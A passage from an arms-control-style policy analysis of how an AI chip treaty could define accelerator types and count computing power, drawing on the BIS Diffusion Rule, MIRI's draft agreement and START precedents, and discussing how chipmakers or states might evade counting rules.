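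| H100 and H20 modules | Same | Different | Same | Different | Measured speed, then fuse records |
| H100 and H200 modules | Same | Different | Same | Different | X-ray and a memory test |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | Same, if the dies match | Different | Different | Usually different | Teardown and foundry records |
| RTX 4090 with 24 GB and 48 GB | Same | Same | Different | Same | Memory test and board photographs |
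| RTX 3080 with and without the limiter | Same | Same | Same | Same, apart from a label | Device identifier and measured speed |

The die is the best basis for identifying a type because it is the hardest part to change. Designing a new one takes years, and few foundries can manufacture it. A maker can change the memory, the board or the product name in much less time.

However, counting dies works poorly across different makers. AMD's MI300X has eight computing dies and a TPP of 20,918, while the H100 has one die and a TPP of 15,832. The MI300X would count eight times as much as the H100, although its TPP is only 32 percent higher. The American company Cerebras makes a 46,225-square-millimetre processor from almost an entire wafer, and because it is a single piece of silicon, it would count the same as the H100.

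Counting each package as one would have a similar flaw, because a Rubin package is far faster than an H100. A treaty could instead identify a type by its computing dies and memory, and give every package of that type a fixed number based on measured performance, similar to the warhead numbers in START I. A one-die Blackwell would have a lower number than the two-die version, regardless of which one Nvidia called a GPU.

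A count of packages would still leave out dies waiting for assembly. Notebookcheck reported that Huawei was on course to make 653,000 Ascend 910Cs from TSMC dies, which would take about 1.3 million of them, and had enough in stock to continue until the following summer. High-bandwidth memory was harder to get. A treaty that counted only finished packages would have missed the loose dies, which Huawei could have turned into accelerators as soon as it obtained the memory. Foundries would therefore have to declare the dies they deliver, and owners would have to account for any not yet in a package.

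## Counting computing power instead of types

A treaty could limit total computing power instead of defining types of accelerators. Each accelerator would count toward the limit in proportion to its performance. A chip 12 percent faster than its predecessor would use up 12 percent more of the limit, and nobody would have to decide whether it was a new type. The United States wrote a rule of this kind in January 2025 for exports to most of the world. A draft treaty published that November applies the idea to clusters of chips.

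### Country quotas in TPP

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS (2025) published a week before Joe Biden left office, gave most countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. The United States and 18 allies had no country quota, and BIS would ordinarily refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The quota limited the total that BIS could license over the three years, so a country that used it up in the first year would have nothing left for the next two. Governments that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice the quota.

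An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota covered 49,898 of them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the quota as equivalent to 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 of "today's advanced GPUs" for a country with an agreement. The number is much lower for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP | Number within 790,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
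| H100 | 15,832 | 49,898 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,944 |
| Rubin package, at its advertised 4-bit speed | 200,000 | 3,950 |

A country that waited for newer chips would have received fewer of them but about the same computing power. If BIS had written "50,000 accelerators" instead, the country could have bought 50,000 Rubin packages, with more than 12 times the TPP of 50,000 H100s.

But BIS counted only the computing power of chips in the strictest control category, 3A090.a, and of equipment containing them. Nvidia's H20 was outside that category, so a country could have filled its quota with H100s and then bought 333,000 H20s, whose combined TPP about equals the quota. Chips exported before 2025 did not count either.

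Small orders had a separate allowance of 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that this equals about 1,700 H100s in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the rule. Companies that met extra security conditions had their own quotas, which did not count against the country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

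These company quotas rose to 5,064,000,000 TPP per country in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, lists the correct figure in a table but then gives it as "around 5 million TPP", which would be 316 H100s. Few readers know TPP well enough to notice a thousandfold error that would be obvious in a count of chips.

Exporters never had to work within the quotas, because BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

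### The H100-equivalent

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. As published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defined an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one H100 module, which it put at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a TPP of 15,840 without sparsity. The current text uses 989 trillion and 15,824.

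A set of chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the threshold at 16. The current draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is the amount in 16 H100s.

MIRI chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number also fits the draft's limits on training, which requires approval above 10²² operations and is banned above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the first limit and about two years to reach the second. These times assume that the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers, the times would double.

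Even rounding can matter at the threshold. At the data sheet's 989.5 trillion operations per second, sixteen H100s total 15,832 trillion, which is below the original limit of 15,840 trillion but above the current limit of 15,824 trillion. Read literally, the change brings two standard eight-chip servers under the treaty. The drafters could avoid this by stating that an H100 always counts as one, but that would be a rule about a type of chip.

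### Chips not yet invented

The draft defines AI chips, without listing them, as those designed primarily for AI computations. It adds that the term may include other hardware that people could effectively repurpose, and it leaves the precise definition to an annex. Its commentary acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so the draft relies on the cluster's total computing power. The treaty applies if that total exceeds the threshold and the owner could configure the chips to train or run AI models, even if the chips were unknown when the parties signed it.

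This could cover a lot of ordinary equipment. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 48 to 160 PCs would match 16 H100s. Measured by TPP, 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards would match them. A gaming café with that many cards would be a covered cluster if they counted as AI chips, which the draft defines to include GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis of AI agreements, and the Diffusion Rule counted only one control category. Both exclusions require sorting chips by type before adding up their computing power.

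As chips get faster, a different problem arises, because a single package could exceed the threshold. A Rubin package with a TPP of 200,000 counts as 12.6 H100-equivalents, so two of them exceed the threshold, and a package about 27 percent faster would exceed it alone. Heim similarly said of the American controls that exponentially improving chips, perhaps including Apple's desktop processors, will eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

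MIRI's draft would slow this down by letting the treaty's technical body monitor or prohibit research into faster or more efficient AI chips. The same body could propose new technical definitions, but the United States or China could veto them. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change how large a cluster must be to be covered, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The director-general could not use this emergency power to change the formula for rating chips.

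### The effect of number format

Developers often use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to run trained models, and increasingly to train them, giving up some precision for speed. Sparsity raises the advertised speed further, but helps only if the developer has prepared the model so the chip can skip enough zeros.

The table gives Nvidia's figures for Blackwell Ultra in its rack-sized machines. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

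| Number format | Speed | Speed with sparsity | TPP | TPP with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 4-bit | 15,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |

The chip's speed ranges from 2,500 to 20,000, a factor of eight. Multiplying by bit length narrows the range to a factor of two, from 2.5 to 5.1 H100-equivalents. Without sparsity, the chip counts as either 2.5 or 3.8 H100-equivalents, depending on whether its 4-bit speed is included.

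The BIS rule excludes sparsity and uses the number format that gives the highest TPP, which is 60,000 for Blackwell Ultra. MIRI's draft also excludes sparsity but does not specify a format. Its two measures, 16-bit speed and TPP, agree for the H100 because that chip has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits. For Blackwell Ultra, the highest TPP is 50% higher than the 16-bit TPP, so the two measures can disagree. An owner could keep six packages below the arithmetic threshold by the 16-bit measure, but only four by the highest TPP.

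A maker could exploit either choice. If the highest TPP counted, Nvidia could slow down Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit arithmetic and cut its rating from 60,000 to 40,000 without losing speed on longer numbers. If only 16-bit speed counted, a maker could add 4-bit speed without raising the rating. The earlier Blackwell chip in Nvidia's racks would have the same rating as Blackwell Ultra because their 16-bit speeds are equal, even though it performs 10,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and Blackwell Ultra performs 15,000 trillion.

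Rubin has a compression feature that raises the same question as sparsity. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for running models on Rubin but 35,000 trillion for training them, and attributes the higher figure partly to this feature. If regulators treated the feature like sparsity, Rubin's TPP would be 140,000 instead of 200,000, and the Diffusion Rule's quota would have covered 5,642 packages instead of 3,950.

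### Who assigns the rating

An inspector cannot determine a chip's TPP by looking at it. Somebody has to calculate the figure for each model and apply it to every unit of that model, as START I did with warhead numbers. A treaty that uses a formula for computing power therefore still has to define types, but it no longer has to specify how much one type must differ from another.

The January 2026 licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security already relies on all the chips in a batch being the same, because the laboratory tests only a sample. MIRI's draft requires each country to register its covered clusters, listing the type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and to update the register at least every 90 days. To check the total computing power, inspectors would multiply each quantity by the rating for that type. They would still have to distinguish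 an H20, rated at 0.15 H100-equivalents, from an H100 with the same form of board.

Parties could then disagree about a chip's rated computing power instead of its type. Introl rounds the speed of AMD's MI325X to 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,800 instead of about 20,918. The American chip tariff applies to this chip only if its TPP is above 20,800, so an importer would owe 25 percent under AMD's own figure but nothing under the rounded one. A treaty would need an agreed table of ratings, or at least an agreed way to measure and round them.

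### Memory and links

The commentary on MIRI's draft says that other features, such as high-bandwidth memory, also matter for training, but that operations per second are more important overall. This simplification is reasonable for training, but much less so for generating text. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although it reads from memory 43 percent faster.

The H20 is a more extreme case. If only arithmetic performance counted, an owner could have 106 H20s without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. Their combined memory bandwidth would be 424,000 gigabytes per second, about eight times that of 16 H100s. The draft's newer memory test reduces the number to 13, because 14 H20s have 1,344 gigabytes of memory, which is over the limit. The test also makes the argument over Blackwell Ultra's number formats irrelevant, since five packages hold 1,440 gigabytes and would be covered at either rating.

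Memory capacity is only a rough substitute for memory bandwidth. A formula could include bandwidth directly, but the negotiators would then have to agree on its weight. If arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth each made up half of the score, an H20 would count as 0.67 of an H100. If bandwidth made up a tenth, it would count as 0.25, so a country with many H20s would argue for the smaller weight.

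The Diffusion Rule's quotas took no account of links between chips, but MIRI's draft uses them to decide which chips belong to one cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Twenty-five gigabits per second is about 3 gigabytes per second, while an H100's dedicated links carry 900 gigabytes per second. Two distant sites with sixteen H100s each could therefore stay outside the treaty if the line between them was slow enough and inspectors could not show that they shared work.

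Link speed is also hard to define. In the American rule of January 2026, the measure of link bandwidth excludes connections to other chips in the same package. A maker that put four dies in one package instead of two would exclude some of its fastest links from that measure.

### Changing the formula

The best argument for a formula is that small differences between chips have only small legal effects. Under a 10 percent margin for new types, a treaty can treat a chip that is 9 percent faster than the baseline very differently from one that is 11 percent faster. Under a formula, the second chip counts for about 2 percent more than the first. A maker also gains nothing by renaming a chip, and a company that starts making accelerators after the treaty is signed faces the same limit as Nvidia.

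But those benefits last only while the formula measures what makes chips useful for AI. Nvidia's products for China showed how quickly a designer can shift performance into whatever a formula leaves out. TPP is based on multiply-and-add steps, so a future processor that ran models mostly by looking up stored results might have a low TPP even if it were very capable.

BIS can correct its formula alone, but treaty parties would have to agree to a correction that makes some of them lose. Suppose a treaty allows two countries 100 million TPP each, based on 16-bit speed. One country has 6,316 H100s and the other has 2,500 Blackwell Ultra packages, so both are at the limit. If the parties counted each chip's highest TPP instead, the first country's total would stay the same. The second country's would rise to 150 million, and it would have to give up 834 packages. Under MIRI's draft, the second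 country could veto the change if it were the United States or China.

The parties could make the change easier to accept by keeping the old ratings for existing chips and applying the new formula only to later models. They would then have to define what counts as a later model. A maker whose next chip would be rated lower under the old formula than under the new one would have good reason to present it as a version of an existing chip.

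## A sample type rule applied to real accelerators

Even a treaty that rates accelerators by a formula needs a rule for deciding when a chip is a new model with its own rating. The illustrative rule below follows the pattern of the missile treaties, and no government has proposed it.

1. For each type, the parties record the design of the computing dies, the number of those dies in a package, and four values: peak speed on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and link speed to other accelerators.
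2. An accelerator is a new type if, compared with each type declared before it, it has a different die design, a different number of dies, or at least one recorded value that is higher or lower by a set percentage.
3. An accelerator that differs by less belongs to the existing type. Its owner may declare it a variant if inspectors can tell it from the rest.
4. Every accelerator of a type, including every variant, counts for the same number of points, based on the speed first recorded for that type.

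As in START I, a new type of chip may differ from one earlier type in its die and from another in its memory. "Declared before" includes retired types, so an owner cannot get a fresh count by rebuilding an old design.

### Six accelerators under the rule

The table lists the makers' figures for one package. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds count both directions.

| Chip | Computing dies | 16-bit speed | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Link speed, GB/s |
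|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB version) | 1 | 312 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1, same design as the H100 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 2 | 4,000 | 288 | 19,200 | 3,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 752 | 128 | 3,200 | 784 |

Nvidia lists the H200's arithmetic speed with sparsity, so the table halves it. Rubin's data sheet gives a 16-bit speed without sparsity, but Nvidia marks the advertised 4-bit speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second as a sparse figure. The B200's memory figure comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* and is for the chip in Nvidia's racks. Huawei's figures come from its technical paper on the CloudMatrix384 machine, which gives link speed in one direction only, so the table doubles it.

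All six chips are separate types whether the margin is 5, 10 or 20 percent. Only the H100 and H200 share a die design. They also have the same arithmetic speed and the same links, but the H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth and 76 percent more memory. The H200 is therefore a new type at all three margins, but it would be the same type as the H100 if negotiators left memory bandwidth and capacity out of the rule.

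Whether the H100 and H200 should count as one type depends on the treaty's purpose. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200's extra memory matters most when a trained model handles long inputs, and it kept the H200 selling after Blackwell arrived. A treaty that covered only training could reasonably treat them as one type, but a treaty that also limited the use of trained models would need to separate them.

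The same SemiAnalysis page lists the H200's link speed as 450 gigabytes per second, half of Nvidia's figure, because it counts only one direction. If the rule did not specify whether to count one direction or both, a maker could halve the recorded value without changing the chip.

If the rule compared only arithmetic speed, with a 20 percent margin, the Ascend 910C's classification would depend on whose figure was used. Huawei's figure of 752 trillion operations per second is 24 percent below the H100's speed, which would make the 910C a new type. The outside estimate of 800 trillion that TrendForce cites is 19 percent below, which would make it an H100. The rule also compares die designs, which prevents this problem here but could not help with two products that use the same die.

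### Where the margin matters

Whether products with the same dies count as the same type often depends on the percentage. "Same" in this table means the owner could at most declare a variant.

| Compared | Largest known difference | At 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 plug-in card, in two versions of its data sheet | Arithmetic, 5% | New | Same | Same |
| B200 on an eight-chip board and in a rack | Arithmetic, 11% | New | New | Same |
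| Rubin in a rack and on an eight-package board | Memory bandwidth, 15% | New | New | Same |
| H200 module and H200 NVL card | Arithmetic, 16% | New | New | Same |
| Rubin, in the data sheets of January and October 2026 | Link speed, 17% | New | New | Same |
| H100 module and H100 NVL card | Link speed, 33% | New | New | New |

Two of these rows compare documents about the same product. Halving the sparse figure in Nvidia (2024) gives 800 trillion operations per second for the H100 plug-in card, while Nvidia's other version of the sheet gives 756 trillion.

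Rubin's specifications changed more. Amir (2026) reported on 31 October, in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, that the company had quietly edited them. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory bandwidth fell from 22,000 to 19,200 gigabytes per second and link speed from 3,600 to 3,000, while arithmetic speed stayed the same. Memory bandwidth fell further on the eight-package board, where the total of 130,000 gigabytes per second comes to 16,250 per package, 15 percent less than in the rack.

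Nvidia had raised Rubin's planned memory bandwidth before lowering it. In March 2025 it announced 13,000 gigabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reported an increase to 20,500, and Nvidia later gave a figure of 22,000. SemiAnalysis expected the first chips to reach only about 20,000, because memory suppliers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements. If inspectors had used the 2025 announcement as the baseline, the finished chip would have had 48 percent more bandwidth than the baseline, making it a new type at all three margins.

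Even the number of dies can change during development. Lockwood's notes list Rubin Ultra with four large dies and a release in the second half of 2027. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version over manufacturing concerns. As with the H100, the parties would have to record the traits from finished chips.

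In these six cases, a 10 percent margin gives almost the same results as a 5 percent margin. A 20 percent margin avoids treating revised documents and power settings as new types. It would still count new generations as new types, because every recorded value rose by at least 36 percent from the H200 to the B200 and from the B200 to Rubin. However, an owner could make a chip 19 percent faster on the same die and still count it at the old number of points. An owner with 100,000 of these chips would gain the equivalent of 19,000 uncounted chips.

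The other tests of the rule involve an owner who has reached the treaty's points limit and wants more computing power without using more points.

### Ten small steps

Suppose the margin is 5 percent and a type has a recorded speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second. The owner declares a variant that is 4.9 percent faster, then another that is 4.9 percent faster than the first, and so on. After ten steps, the chip runs at 1,000 × 1.049¹⁰, or about 1,613 trillion operations per second. It is 61 percent faster than the original but still counts for the same number of points.

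A wider margin makes this worse. Ten steps of 9.9 percent raise the speed to 2,570 trillion, while ten of 19.9 percent raise it to about 6,140 trillion, more than six times the original.

The parties could stop the chain by adding a sentence to the second clause that requires them to measure every later chip against a fixed baseline, the values first recorded for the type, and never against a variant. The chip in the second step, at 1,100 trillion, would then be 10.04 percent above the baseline and count as a new type under either a 5 or a 10 percent margin.

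This remedy doesn't require the owner to reveal any new secrets, because the parties already have the old values. But the parties would have to keep working samples of every declared type, along with the software and power settings from the original test, perhaps for decades. The remedy would also create some pointless new types. A chip at 1,051 trillion would be a new type even if the owner had already declared a variant at 1,049 trillion, and the parties would spend time testing and listing it. This would be more a nuisance than a loophole, because the new type's count would rise in proportion to its speed.

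### Parts switched off at the factory

A maker could also ship a die with working parts switched off, have inspectors record the lower speed, and switch the parts on later. The H100 uses 132 of the 144 arithmetic blocks on its die. If all 144 ran at the chip's current clock rate, its speed would rise from 989 to 1,079 trillion operations per second. This 9 percent gain would make it a new type if the rule's margin were 5 percent, but not if it were 10 percent.

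The H20 has more to regain. It runs at 148 trillion, and a complete die would reach 1,079.

The parties could rate every product by the speed of its fully enabled die. Switching disabled parts back on would then gain the owner nothing, but the H20 would count for 7.3 times its actual speed. Few buyers would accept that, so makers might scrap partly defective dies that they could otherwise sell as slower products.

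A milder version of the rule would exclude blocks that the maker had permanently disabled with fuses. If the H100's 12 unused blocks and the H20's 66 were all fused off, the two chips would count at 989 and 585 trillion operations per second, the speeds their remaining blocks could reach. The H20's count would still be four times its actual speed, which would raise a false alarm about an honest owner. To lower the count, the maker would have to show that nobody could undo the remaining slowdown.

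The maker would also have to open its fuse records to inspectors. These records would show what share of its dies work properly, which chipmakers keep secret because it reveals their costs. Inspectors would want to try switching on some disabled blocks with the maker's own keys, and preparing that test for each new product could take weeks.

### Understated data sheets

An owner might list a chip's speed as 1,040 trillion operations per second on its data sheet when the chip can reach 1,150. If the baseline is 1,000, the listed speed is within a 5 percent margin, but the real speed is 15 percent above the baseline.

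Honest manufacturers' data sheets are also inconsistent. The 2024 copy of the H100's sheet still lists the module's preliminary memory bandwidth. For the H100 NVL, Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion sparse operations per second for a pair of cards, or 1,979 each. Another Nvidia version of the sheet lists 1,671 for one card, 16 percent less. An inspector could not conclude from these discrepancies that Nvidia was cheating.

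Running the chip in front of inspectors would usually understate its peak speed, because programs rarely reach that peak. Suppose the old chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and the inspectors' program reaches 80 percent of it, so they measure 800 trillion. The new chip has a peak of 1,150 trillion, but the same program reaches only 70 percent of it because nobody has tuned the program for that chip, so they measure 805 trillion. The new chip appears less than 1 percent faster, although its peak is 15 percent higher. Inspectors could check the result by calculating the peak speed from the number of arithmetic units on the die and the measured clock rate. They would also need time to write better test programs, and the right to use their own programs instead of the owner's.

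Measurement errors also cause false alarms. If a new chip is actually 3 percent faster than an old one, but inspectors measure the new chip's speed 3 percent too high and the old chip's 3 percent too low, the new chip will appear 9.4 percent faster. To keep it below a 5 percent threshold, they would have to measure both speeds to within about 1 percent. With a 20 percent threshold, they could tolerate errors of up to 7.6 percent. New START set its margin for missile dimensions equal to the measurement tolerance, but a treaty on chip speed would need a margin wider than its measurement tolerance.

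Test runs would be the most intrusive remedy for a company about to launch a product. The company would have to give inspectors working chips and low-level software before its competitors had seen either. If it releases a new generation every year, a month of testing would take up a twelfth of the product's time on the market.

### Performance that arrives later

Software can make a chip more useful without changing any of its recorded values. If a training program uses 40 percent of an accelerator's peak speed and an improved version uses 56 percent, the same chip does 40 percent more work in the same time. The sample rule should ignore these gains, as it does, because otherwise every improvement in a program could reclassify millions of unchanged chips. Negotiators worried about such gains could lower the total points limit over time.

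Firmware that raises the clock rate or power limit, however, changes the recorded peak. Nvidia's sheet describes the H200's power limit of 700 watts as "configurable". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* described an unconfirmed plan to raise Rubin's limit by 500 watts to 2,300, which could allow higher clock rates and faster memory. If a firmware update later ran Rubin's memory at the original target of 22,000 gigabytes per second, bandwidth would rise 15 percent. Under a rule with a 5 or 10 percent margin, chips already installed would then become a new type.

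Testing at the highest power the hardware accepts would catch some of this in advance. To catch the rest, inspectors could test installed chips at random. If 5 percent of a stock ran altered firmware, a random sample of 59 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent did, inspectors would need a sample of 299 for the same chance. One faster chip could then raise the count for the whole type, as a single heavy missile made its whole type heavy under START I.

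A company could sell its product without waiting for these later tests, but secrecy would be a greater problem. Inspectors working inside data centres would interrupt customers' jobs and might learn what those customers were running. An owner could also be punished for one operator's experiment. If a technician raised the clock rate of a single chip by 11 percent, a stock of 100,000 could count as 111,000. To prevent this, the parties could require several such chips, from more than one site, before changing the count. They could not safely assume that a firmware limit would hold, because miners defeated Nvidia's limiter.

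### Samples that never become products

If the treaty exempted chips still in development, an owner could keep calling its chips engineering samples to avoid having them counted. A Rubin package has about four times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 10,000 uncounted "samples" would provide the computing power of about 40,000 H100s.

A cap on samples should therefore limit their total speed. A cap equal to 1,000 H100s would allow 247 Rubin packages, enough for three full racks of 72. The cap would have to cover all of an owner's samples together, since the owner could otherwise get a new allowance with every die revision. The exemption could end twelve months after the first sample left the packaging plant. New START similarly applied to a new missile once it first left the factory. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* adds that the owner had to give 48 hours' notice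 before a solid-fuel missile left. For accelerators, one notice per batch would be enough.

Such a tight cap would delay honest companies. Nvidia says on its product page that more than 80 partners build on its rack design. If 80 of them each received one Rubin rack for development, the racks' combined speed would equal that of about 23,300 H100s, 23 times the cap. The partners would have to share racks or wait. Raising the cap to 23,300 would remove the delay but also let an owner run a very large cluster outside the limits.

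The company would also have to tell a rival government about chips it had not yet announced. Some false alarms would come from failed samples, which are common and often end up in drawers. Each would count toward the cap until an inspector saw it destroyed.

### A flood of variants

Suppose an owner declares 200 variants of one type in a year. Their declared specifications differ from the type's by less than 5 percent, but one variant is actually 30 percent faster. If the laboratory tests one variant a week, or 50 a year, and chooses them at random, it has a 75 percent chance of missing the faster chip in the first year. Testing all 200 would take four years, by which time the chip would probably be obsolete.

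START I discouraged trivial variants by making owners exhibit the differences. According to the Federation of American Scientists, owners also had an implicit obligation to make distinguishing features "meaningful", and the other side could complain to the joint commission if they weren't. But having a commission discuss 200 chips would only lengthen the queue.

A default rating would work better. Each chip of a new variant would count as a fully enabled die until the laboratory has tested the variant or the two sides have agreed on it. The owner would bear the burden of any delay its declarations caused. The parties could also limit each owner to, say, five untested declarations at a time.

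The same default could cover a slower chip that an owner wants to list as a new type with a lower count. This would be hard on honest sellers of slower products, because an H20, for example, would count for 7.3 times its actual speed during a 90-day wait, and buyers might delay their orders until it received its own rating. Applying the default would not reveal anything new about the chip, and the only false alarm would be the temporary overcount.

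Makers also have legitimate reasons for selling many versions. Nvidia sold at least seven products with the H100's die, so a limit of one or two variants per type would be too strict.

### Who should decide, and how quickly

Missile disputes moved too slowly to serve as a model for chips. Russia left American questions about the RS-24 unanswered for well over a year. Nvidia planned to release Rubin Ultra about a year after Rubin, so a newer chip could come out before a dispute that long ended.

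Many chips would also ship during a dispute. At its current rate of at least 72,000 Rubin packages a month, Nvidia would ship another 216,000 before a decision that took 90 days, and about 1.3 million before one that took 18 months.

Most disputes under the sample rule would be about measurements, which laboratories can settle faster than diplomats can. The American licensing rule of January 2026 relies on American laboratories, an arrangement China would be unlikely to accept in a treaty. Each side could instead name one laboratory, and both laboratories would test the same sealed samples. If their results were within 2 percent of each other, both sides would accept the average. If not, a third laboratory that both governments had approved in advance would repeat the test.

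A laboratory cannot decide some questions, such as whether a revised die has a new "design", because the answer depends on what the negotiators meant by the word. A small panel of engineers and lawyers, with a chair from a third country, could rule on such cases within 30 days. The chair would be hard to choose, because the countries with the most expertise in making chips, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, also sell to both sides or depend on one of them for security.

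Governments may not agree to let a panel outvote them. In MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China can each veto new technical definitions. If their consent is also necessary for individual chips, the count that applies during a dispute matters more than who sits on the panel, because it determines which side gains by stalling. START I used the owner's figure for throw-weight during a dispute, so an owner who had understated it could benefit from delay. If the default count for chips were high, the rival could benefit instead by objecting to every new chip.

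A time limit on objections would reduce that risk. In one possible schedule, the owner would submit samples 60 days before the first sale, and the laboratories would report within 30 days. The other side would then have 15 days to object and the panel 30 days to rule. If the panel missed its deadline, the laboratories' figure would apply from the 75th day after submission.

A quick decision might be wrong, so the parties would need a way to correct it. Suppose later tests raised a type's count by 10 percent. An owner already at the limit with 100,000 chips of that type would have to switch off 9,091 of them, and would need some weeks to move customers' work to other machines.
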